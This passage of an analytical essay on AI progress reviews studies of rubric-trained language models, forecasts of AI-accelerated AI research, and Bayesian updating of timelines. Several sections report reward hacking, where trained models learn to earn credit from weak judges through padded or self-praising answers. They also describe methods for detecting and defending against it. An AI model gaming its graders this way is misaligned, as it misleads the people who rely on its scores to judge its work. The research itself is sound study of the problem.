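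Ant Group's task is closer to ordinary programming. An application with invalid code scores 0, one that would fail when run scores 0.1, and only a working one scores higher, depending on how well it does what the user asked. The judge also identifies the code responsible for each fault, and training changes those parts most. The gain of 14.4 percentage points is large, but a judge can trace a web application's behaviour in its code, which it can't do for something like a plan to enter a new market.

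Autorubric shows that gains can reverse. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The drop in the judge's own scores suggests overtraining rather than a model that had learned to exploit the judge, since such a model would keep scoring better while its answers got worse. Rao and Callison-Burch reported the best of ten checkpoints and chose it using the same 81 prompts on which they measured the gain, so the reported gain of 0.039 is probably too high.

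Three of these studies used a much stronger model as the judge. QUBRIC also built its rubrics from stronger models' answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge. A company training the world's best model has no stronger model to learn from, and would have to rely on experts or on work being easier to judge than to do.

### How a model learns to please its judge

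Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how much of a rising score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

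With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. By the end, most of what the model was learning to get credit for was wrong, according to the panel. With the strong judge, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge about as much.

The judges' mistakes were split about evenly among three kinds. In the ibuprofen example, a rubric might require an answer to warn about bleeding and list the symptoms that need urgent care. A judge might give credit for the warning alone. It might count "be careful with this combination" as a warning about bleeding, even if the answer never mentions bleeding. Or it might accept a remark about upset stomachs because the topic is related. The strong judge made these mistakes about a seventh as often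 as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions.

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. After medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

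The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. An answer can therefore gain points by adding facts and lose few for false or irrelevant sentences. This imbalance would be hard to fix for strategy or research, because it is harder to list the ways a plan can be bad than the topics it should cover.

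### Detecting the problem

A panel of stronger judges can expose a model that exploits a weak one, but it is expensive, and a frontier laboratory may not have stronger judges. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how probable the same model finds those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [ln p(answer, given the question) − ln p(answer, given the question and rubric)]

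The average is per fragment of text. A gap close to zero means that the model already writes as it would if given the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. The training judge's scores peaked at or near the end of every run, so someone relying on them would have had no reason to stop training earlier. However, each setting had only one training run, and the panel also consisted of models, so it might miss some of the same flaws as the judges.

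Researchers can study the problem more directly by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for a pointless feature, such as praising its own answer. Recording the two parts separately let them see when the model began to exploit the bonus. It did so in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478, so a short experiment could miss the problem. It began sooner when good answers already tended to have the rewarded feature.

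On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the planted flaw, but 36.1 after learning to praise itself. Some of the other flawed runs showed almost no decline on a general benchmark where a judge model picks the better of two answers, perhaps because that judge also favored the features the flawed training rewarded. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the moment the exploitation begins.

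Developers can also look for exploitable flaws before training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the flaw a model exploits first is usually the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model already produces the pattern that exploits it, and how often the judge accepts that pattern.

### Which defences help

A stronger judge is the best-tested defence. With the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training. The strong judge also roughly halved the loss of overall quality that the panel found when judging without the rubric.

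Developers can also give the judge less to do. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to answer questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time on a clock, a model only extracts that answer from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct answer, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge grades the remaining criteria without access to the image, because it might otherwise give credit for details that are in the image but not in the response. A response that fails an essential criterion gets no credit, however many minor ones it meets.

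These measures reduced false credit. Across 15 benchmarks, the model scored 4.7 points higher than before training, but only 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than models trained in the ordinary way with an automatic check. The measures mostly move criteria from the judge to a program, so they offer the least protection for work with few parts that a program can check.

The obvious remedy for rubrics that reward length and completeness is to add more penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this but haven't done so. Developers could also limit the length of answers, but that wouldn't address short answers that are confidently wrong.

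### What laboratories have reported

The claim that frontier models can learn without an automatic checker became prominent in July 2025, when a general-purpose OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said proofs are hard to verify because they run to several pages and take experts hours to grade. The result suggested that OpenAI had found a way to train models on work that has no simple answer key.

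The olympiad result is weaker evidence about judgment. Experts who spend an hour on a proof nearly always agree on whether it is correct, because each step either follows or doesn't. A model could learn to check steps internally without getting any better at assessing a business plan. OpenAI said it hadn't used methods specific to the task, but the model may still have practised on many other proofs. The result shows that training can succeed when grading is slow but experts agree, and leaves open whether it can succeed when they disagree.

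The press also reported that summer that OpenAI had a "universal verifier", a model that could grade another model's answers in many fields. The rumour is plausible, since many laboratories use models as judges, but "universal" is a strong claim. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgments of medical answers with the majority view of their panel, and in 4.4% of cases GPT-5 credited a criterion that the majority had rejected. Those answers came from a model that hadn't yet trained against a judge. Such training would push the model towards answers that the judge wrongly credits.

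The technical reports of 2026 contain more detail but cover smaller models. Ant Group's report comes closest to describing a large commercial model. Amazon's QUBRIC team also trained a shopping assistant, whose helpfulness score rose from 55.1 with automatic checks alone to 67.6 with rubrics written for each question. However, the assistant also began to repeat recommendations and invent product codes. The team mostly fixed this by adding general rules. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba report consistent gains on the company's internal tests.

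These reports show that companies find rubric training useful in their products, but provide little evidence about whether it can give a frontier model research taste or strategic judgment. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best training methods secret, so the lack of published success isn't strong evidence of failure.

### What would make a laboratory's report convincing

A convincing report would rely on experts who don't know which model wrote each answer and who judge the work as a whole, without the training rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when it stopped using the rubric, so a higher rubric score can't replace this test. If experts truly preferred the trained model's work 55% of the time, the laboratory would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of these should use answers of equal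 length, since rubric training tends to make answers longer.

The laboratory should also test the model in fields that were absent from the training questions and had no similar rubrics. For example, a model trained on medical advice and product design could be tested on judging research proposals or choosing where a charity should work. To rule out transfer from mathematics and code, the report should compare the model with a copy trained on checkable problems using the same amount of compute. The judge should be no stronger than the model being trained, or the result may not apply to the most capable models.

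Finally, the gains should persist under longer training. The report should show expert ratings at regular intervals, well past the point where the laboratory would normally stop training. If Mahmoud and colleagues had ended their weak-judge medical run at step 200, they would have seen a clear improvement on HealthBench and missed the decline that followed.

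## Can AI research speed up while the gap stays open?

AI could speed up AI research even if rubric training never gives models good judgment, because people can keep making the judgments while models do the rest. Faster research could then bring every other capability closer, including the hard-to-verify ones. METR (2026) raised this possibility in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that a catastrophe from AI automating research was very unlikely. METR agreed with that conclusion for the models of the time, but objected that the argument overlooked that a large speed-up could come before full automation.

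### How one slow step limits the whole

The case for expecting weak judgment to hold back research rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes six weeks of writing code and running experiments, and four weeks of choosing the question, designing the experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, they take 0.6 weeks, and the whole project drops from ten weeks to 4.6, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would still take four weeks, which is only 2.5 times faster.

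In this example, the slow part also grows from 40% to 87% of the time people spend on the project. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

The possible speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work is judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that part didn't speed up and everything else took no time, research would be about 11 times faster at a share of 9% and 20 times faster at 5%. Anthropic doesn't say how it arrived at that share, and interpreting results and reviewing code also require judgment.

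### Ways around the bottleneck

People can supply the judgment that models lack. In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and created the scoring method.

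This arrangement stops working when people run out of time. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day directing and checking them would have 84 minutes for each agent-workday. That may be plenty for a task with good tests, but it is very little for judging an unfamiliar research design. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge needed to notice mistakes.

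Experiments that are quick to run can also make up for poor choices. For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Claude can try a change, time it and move on, so it doesn't have to predict which changes will help.

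The cost of each experiment determines how far this can go. Suppose one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of a model's. If each experiment costs $20, a success costs $100 with the researcher's ideas and $1,000 with the model's, and the savings from cheap AI labour could easily cover the difference. If each experiment is a $1 million training run, a success costs $5 million or $50 million. A company can test ideas on small models first, but the results may not hold for larger ones. The agents' result on supervision, for instance, didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

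Computing power therefore limits research even when labour is plentiful. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, cites a rough formula from Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If computing power stayed the same, researchers would have to work 3.5 times faster to double the pace of research. Working ten times faster would make research only 3.5 times faster.

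### Changing the mix of work

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. But if code becomes cheap, researchers can choose projects that need more code and less deliberation. Someone who used to spend a week thinking about which of thirty settings to use might now test all thirty. Kwa models this with a standard formula from economics:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

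U is the overall speed-up in a researcher's work, β the share of time that went on coding before AI, g the speed-up in coding, and σ how easily coding can replace other work. When σ is 0, nothing can replace anything else and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When σ is 1, it becomes g^β. For the ten-week project, treating all six fast weeks as coding, it gives these results:

| How easily coding replaces judgment (σ) | Overall speed-up |
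|---|---|
| 0 (not at all) | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 |

Kwa argues that Anthropic's data rule out the top row. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and every project still needed the same mix of coding and other work, their code output could at most double, because the other work would take as long as before. He estimates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

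That argument holds only if the new code is about as useful as the old. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per completed change when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and lowers the simplest version of Kwa's estimate (σ = 1) from 2.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a tool at METR that diagrams a project's tasks and their dependencies. A commenter on Kwa's note reported testing product ideas faster but finding good ones about as often as before, which is what a strict bottleneck would produce.

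Researchers may misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do, but the result is still a reason to distrust surveys such as Anthropic's March 2026 poll, in which the median estimate among 130 research staff was a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

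### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether research has sped up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

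The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on this index since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR thinks the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

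Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate, but the internal models don't fit that explanation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the share is exactly 80%, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and the rate without AI would have been about 1.18. Progress would then be 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives 1.3.

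Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So the public can't see how METR weighed the possibility that human judgment will soon become the bottleneck.

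### Does the acceleration mean judgment isn't a bottleneck?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than it is speeding up progress overall. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must advance perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
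2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now it may need to be around ten times.

She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

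Cotra's estimate conflicts with the idea that judgment is a strong bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, researchers can't become ten times faster unless at least 90% of their work speeds up. If judgment took 40% of their time and stayed at human speed, they could never become more than 2.5 times faster. If Cotra is right, judgment takes much less than 40% of their time, AI already helps with it, or researchers have replaced much of it with experiments.

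But her calculation assumes that AI doubles the overall pace of progress, while a literal reading of METR's figures gives a speed-up of 1.6 times. With Greenblatt's exponents, that would require researchers to work only about 2.4 times faster, just under the limit of 2.5. The public figures therefore fit both a research process that has got past the bottleneck and one that is about to reach it.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of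 catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI doubles the pace of progress. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The threshold concerns pace, so a company could meet it while people still made every important research decision.

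### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Both companies have also published measures of how much research AI does. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported on Anthropic's new automation index, the source of the 26% figure for August mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index alongside measures of how well people oversee agents and how the company divides its computing power.

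The index weights tasks by human working time, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. People still supervise the tasks that Claude leads. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude does nearly all the work of fixing a data pipeline. It diagnoses the fault, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer to decide whether to deploy it.

An index of 26% can't explain METR's result by itself. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the speed-up would be only 1.35 by Amdahl's law, compared with the 1.6 calculated above. The remaining speed-up would have to come from Claude's help on tasks that people still lead, or from a change in the mix of work. The index was also below 1% in February, months after the acceleration began. That fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered more at first, though Claude could also have been helping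 a lot without leading.

OpenAI's claim in September to have an automated research intern is about what the system can do, not how much of the company's work it does. The intern works on tasks that people define. OpenAI next aims to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). Much of the difference between the two is research taste, so OpenAI could reach the first goal without much progress towards the second.

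OpenAI also reported that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in mid-August. That figure counts running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown significantly, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

Large gains on both the index and the intern claim are therefore possible without any improvement in judgment, since a person still gives the broad instruction or defines the task. Anthropic has one measure that comes closer to testing judgment. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the model's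 suggestion and the researcher's. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

The moments in the test were chosen because the researcher went wrong, so doing better than the researcher there doesn't show better judgment overall, as Anthropic acknowledges. The improvement from older to newer Claude models is more interesting, though a Claude judge may favour the way newer Claude models reason. The researcher had already chosen the question in every session, so the test covers small decisions within a project but not the choice of which projects to start.

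### How buffer time can shrink while the lag grows

Faster AI research could bring dangerous fuzzy skills closer without any sign that they are catching up. The first row of the table below is the earlier example, in which the fuzzy horizon grows from 4 hours to 167. The other rows suppose that automated research speeds up progress by a further 1.9 times, with different amounts of the benefit reaching fuzzy skills:

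| Speed-up in fuzzy skills | Verifiable doubling time | Fuzzy doubling time | Growth in lag per month | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up in either | 3.6 months | 5.0 months | 0.28 months | 27 months |
| 1.9 times | 1.9 months | 2.6 months | 0.28 months | 14 months |
| 1.45 times | 1.9 months | 3.4 months | 0.45 months | 19 months |
| None | 1.9 months | 5.0 months | 0.62 months | 27 months |

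In the 1.45 row, the lag grows faster than it did before the speed-up, but buffer time still falls by eight months. Someone watching only the gap would wrongly conclude that the danger was receding.

The bottom row, the hopeful case, is plausible because a company that can't tell whether its latest model is better at strategy can't direct its research at strategy, however quickly it can write code and run experiments. METR's figure of 1.9 also applies only to well-specified tasks, so if AI speeds up research mostly where results are easy to measure, the figure overstates progress in judgment, possibly by a lot.

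I would still expect some of the benefit to reach fuzzy skills.

Pretraining loss is easy to measure, so AI can help reduce it. If Greenblatt is right that taste comes mainly from pretraining, this would improve judgment without anyone having to measure judgment itself. Faster research also makes it easier to try new ways of training on fuzzy tasks. An outcome between the second and third rows of speed-up therefore seems more likely than no effect, but no public data show how much Anthropic's acceleration has improved judgment.

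Among other measures, Chan and colleagues propose recording how researchers spend their time, which would help to show whether judgment is becoming the limit. If Claude's share of the work rose from 26% to 60% while the capabilities index grew no faster, something else would be holding research back. The likely limit would be computing power if experiments were ready to run but waiting for machines, or judgment if machines were idle while people decided what to run or reviewed the last results.

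Chan and colleagues also point out that the results of safety research are harder to measure, so it may benefit less from the speed-up than other AI research. Suppose the buffer time before the danger arrives falls from 27 months to 14, and AI makes safety researchers 1.3 times as fast. They would do about 18 months' worth of work at their old pace, a third less than if AI had sped up nothing.

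## How far should each sign move an estimate of the time left?

The length of the buffer depends on how far a hard-to-verify skill still has to go and how quickly it is growing. If the skill grows by steady doublings, the estimate is a simple multiplication:

buffer time = doublings still needed × months per doubling

The number of doublings left is log₂(dangerous level ÷ present level). Going from a 10-hour horizon on strategy tasks to 167 hours, a working month, takes about four doublings. That is 12 months if each doubling takes 3 months, 14.4 months if each takes 3.6, and 20 months if each takes 5. These inputs and the probabilities in the examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured a time horizon for strategy or knows what level would be dangerous.

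Kinniment and colleagues estimate the middle rate, one doubling every 3.6 months, for METR's mostly checkable tasks. At 3.6 or 5 months per doubling, a hard-to-verify skill would never catch up with those tasks, but the buffer would still run out. It would last only eight months longer at the slowest of the three rates than at the fastest.

### How much a single sign should change

Suppose a forecaster is unsure which of the three rates is right, and then sees a sign that is more likely if fuzzy skills are improving quickly. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise the probabilities. The forecaster multiplies each one by the chance of seeing the sign in that case, then divides by the total so that they add up to 1 again:

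| Months per doubling | Probability before | Chance of seeing the sign | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The fastest case is now twice as likely as before, and the slowest is a third as likely. But the expected buffer, the probability-weighted average of the three lengths, falls only from 15.6 to 14.0 months because the three lengths are close together.

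The slow case might instead take 12 months per doubling if current training methods hardly improve judgment. Four doublings would then take 48 months, and the same sign would cut the expected buffer from 24 to 16.8 months. A sign should therefore shorten the estimate more for people who had taken a long wait seriously than for people who already expected fast progress.

The average can also hide the change that matters for planning. In both versions, the chance of having only 12 months rises from 20% to 40%. A safety team with an 18-month project would care more about that increase than about the average.

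### Distance and speed

The sign in that example changes the estimate of the rate, measured in months per doubling. Other signs change the estimate of the level, or how far the skill has already come. If one of these convinced the forecaster that only two doublings remained instead of four, the expected buffer would halve from 15.6 to 7.8 months.

Evidence about the level can move the estimate more than equally strong evidence about the rate. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% chance that two doublings remain and an 80% chance that four do. A sign then appears that had a 60% chance of appearing if two remain and a 10% chance if four do, the same two figures as for the fastest and slowest rates above. The probability that only two remain rises to 60%. At the forecaster's average of 3.9 months per doubling, the expected buffer falls from 14.0 to 10.9 months, about twice the proportional drop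 in the first example.

We also don't know exactly what task length is dangerous, so the distance left is uncertain. If long projects split easily into short tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself be a two-month task. But if agents needed to reach only 80 hours instead of 167, about one doubling fewer would remain, which would shorten the estimate by three to five months.

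Measurements of the level can also mislead. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and was based on only 19 tasks longer than eight hours. In November METR estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. The comparison isn't exact because the new tasks are harder and the year isn't over, but her January forecast now looks more accurate than her revised one. The difference between 27 and 100 hours is 1.9 doublings, or almost seven months at the current pace.

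A burst of progress can come from a one-off jump, a faster rate or both. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the yearly gain on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from about 15 points to about 29 after October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the data quite well. A skill that needed another 30 points would take about 12 months at 29 points a year, 15 months at 1.63 times the old rate and 24 months at the old rate.

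A total or an average can speed up even if none of its parts does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger share of it. An average of fuzzy benchmarks could speed up in the same way if it gave more weight over time to the skills improving fastest.

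### What each sign is worth

The table shows how far each sign should move an estimate if it appeared clearly and its main false alarm were ruled out. A small shift takes up to about a tenth off the expected buffer, a medium shift up to about a third, and a large shift more than that. The sizes are judgments based on the evidence about each sign.

| Sign | Level or rate | Main false alarm | Shift and reason |
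|---|---|---|---|
| Agents do messy delegated work as reliably as benchmark tasks | Level | People delegate easier tasks | Medium. The work is real, but better access to documents and tools could explain much of the gain. |
| A model's chosen research projects turn out as well as experts' choices | Level | Reviewers overrate proposals that later fail | Large. Automated AI research depends directly on this skill. |
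| Forecasts match those of the best human forecasters | Level | Leaked answers and copied market prices | Small. Thorough searching may explain much of the success, and chance limits how far ahead experts can be. |
| Strategies keep beating skilled people who adapt | Level | The model has learned one simulation | Large for dangers that involve human resistance, small for most others. |
| Training only on mathematics and code improves judgment elsewhere | Rate | Better answer formats, or better pretraining at the same time | Large. Judgment could then improve along with skills that developers already know how to train. |
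| Training on judged quality improves work in untrained fields | Rate | The model learns to please its judge | Medium. Developers would have a method, but would still need reliable judges for it. |

Transfer should shorten the estimate a lot, mainly because it would make the slowest cases unlikely. In the example with a slow case of 12 months per doubling, ruling out that case entirely would cut the expected buffer from 24 to 13.7 months. For a forecaster whose slowest case was 5 months per doubling, ruling it out would cut the buffer by less than two months, or only a little more than a tenth.

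Forecasting bots have nearly caught up with professional forecasters, which is one of the clearest results about any hard-to-verify skill. But it should shift the estimate of the time left only slightly, because few of the dangerous skills resemble answering a well-defined question with plenty of published evidence.

Actual results are usually less clear-cut than the table assumes. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs in TASTE, well below the 77% estimated for a human. The model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so it may be barely better than guessing and is probably below a typical researcher. This is a reason to keep some doublings in the estimate for research judgment, but a forecaster can't work out from a single score how many to keep, or how quickly models are getting through them.

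### Counting the same evidence twice

A better base model could improve forecasts, ratings of research proposals and success on delegated work within the same month. Because these three signs would have one cause, a forecaster who updated fully on each would move their estimate much too far.

In the example with the 12-month slow case, the first sign cuts the expected buffer from 24 months to 16.8. A second sign of the same strength would cut it again, to 13.8, if the two signs were independent. If the second sign was certain to follow the first, the estimate should stay at 16.8. A forecaster can check for this overlap by asking how surprising the second sign would be to someone who already knew about the first.

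Forecasters can also double count by updating on progress they already expected. Greenblatt notes that AI speeds up AI research more as it gets closer to automating that research, but his forecasts already allowed for this. Seeing it happen on schedule is no reason to move the date, though the number of months left still falls as time passes.

### What should lengthen the estimate

If a sign would shorten an estimate, its absence should lengthen it. In the first example, the forecaster gave the sign an overall chance of 30%. If it failed to appear in a test good enough to detect it, the probabilities of the three rates would become 0.11, 0.5 and 0.39, and the expected buffer would rise from 15.6 to 16.3 months. With the 12-month slow case, it would rise from 24 to about 27 months. These increases are smaller than the decreases the sign would have caused, because the forecaster thought it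 probably wouldn't appear. If a forecaster confidently expects a sign, its absence should change the estimate more than its appearance would.

In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was faster than before but included no very large jumps, which was a good reason to give less weight to the fastest scenarios. However, by METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months later.

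The rate could also fall. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, because companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. It argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies couldn't keep expanding this training so quickly once it took up a sizable part of their computing budgets. METR still measured about tenfold growth in November. Four doublings would take 30 months at threefold a year, compared with 14 at tenfold.

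The most useful evidence that judgment is improving slowly would come from repeated tests. If two or three generations of models scored the same on a fixed set of research choices while their coding kept improving, the slow cases would become much more likely. The estimate should also lengthen if models' ideas kept failing when people carried them out, or if the gains from rubric training disappeared when experts graded the work. A single disappointing product launch would be much weaker evidence, because companies sometimes release small models or hold back their best ones.

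### Greenblatt's revision

In one of the most detailed revisions of 2026, published in April, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. His estimate was about 26% on a strict definition, under which firing all the human researchers would slow the work by only about 5%.

The odds roughly doubled, from 0.18 to about 0.35 or 0.4. Under Bayes' rule, evidence has this effect when it is about twice as likely if full automation comes by 2028 as if it doesn't. By comparison, the sign in the first example was six times as likely in the fastest case as in the slowest. Greenblatt's revision was therefore fairly modest for someone who had underestimated the horizon on large, easily checked software tasks by a factor of five or more.

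One reason was that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were better than he had expected, as was Opus 4.6 soon afterwards. He also thought that each doubling on easily checked tasks was taking less time than the last, because a model that can find and repair its mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. Such models might also speed up AI research, and he had found that fairly simple supporting software greatly improved their performance on large tasks.

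All of this is evidence about checkable work, and he was more pessimistic about taste. To use expensive experiments more efficiently than top researchers, an AI would need taste at least as good as theirs, which he thought was at least several years away at the current rate. He expected AI to speed up research considerably without such taste, because much progress comes from fairly uninteresting work that fast engineers with mediocre taste could do. He therefore shortened his forecast substantially even though he thought taste was improving slowly.

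Greenblatt also warns that subtracting one milestone's median date from another's can overstate the time between them. His median date for AI that beats top experts at almost everything is about three and a half years after his median for the point when a company would rather lose its human researchers than go back to 2020-era AI. But he expects the interval itself to be only about 1.75 years, assuming the earlier milestone comes before 2035. The medians are further apart than that because both milestones could come very late.

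### The AI Futures Project's revisions

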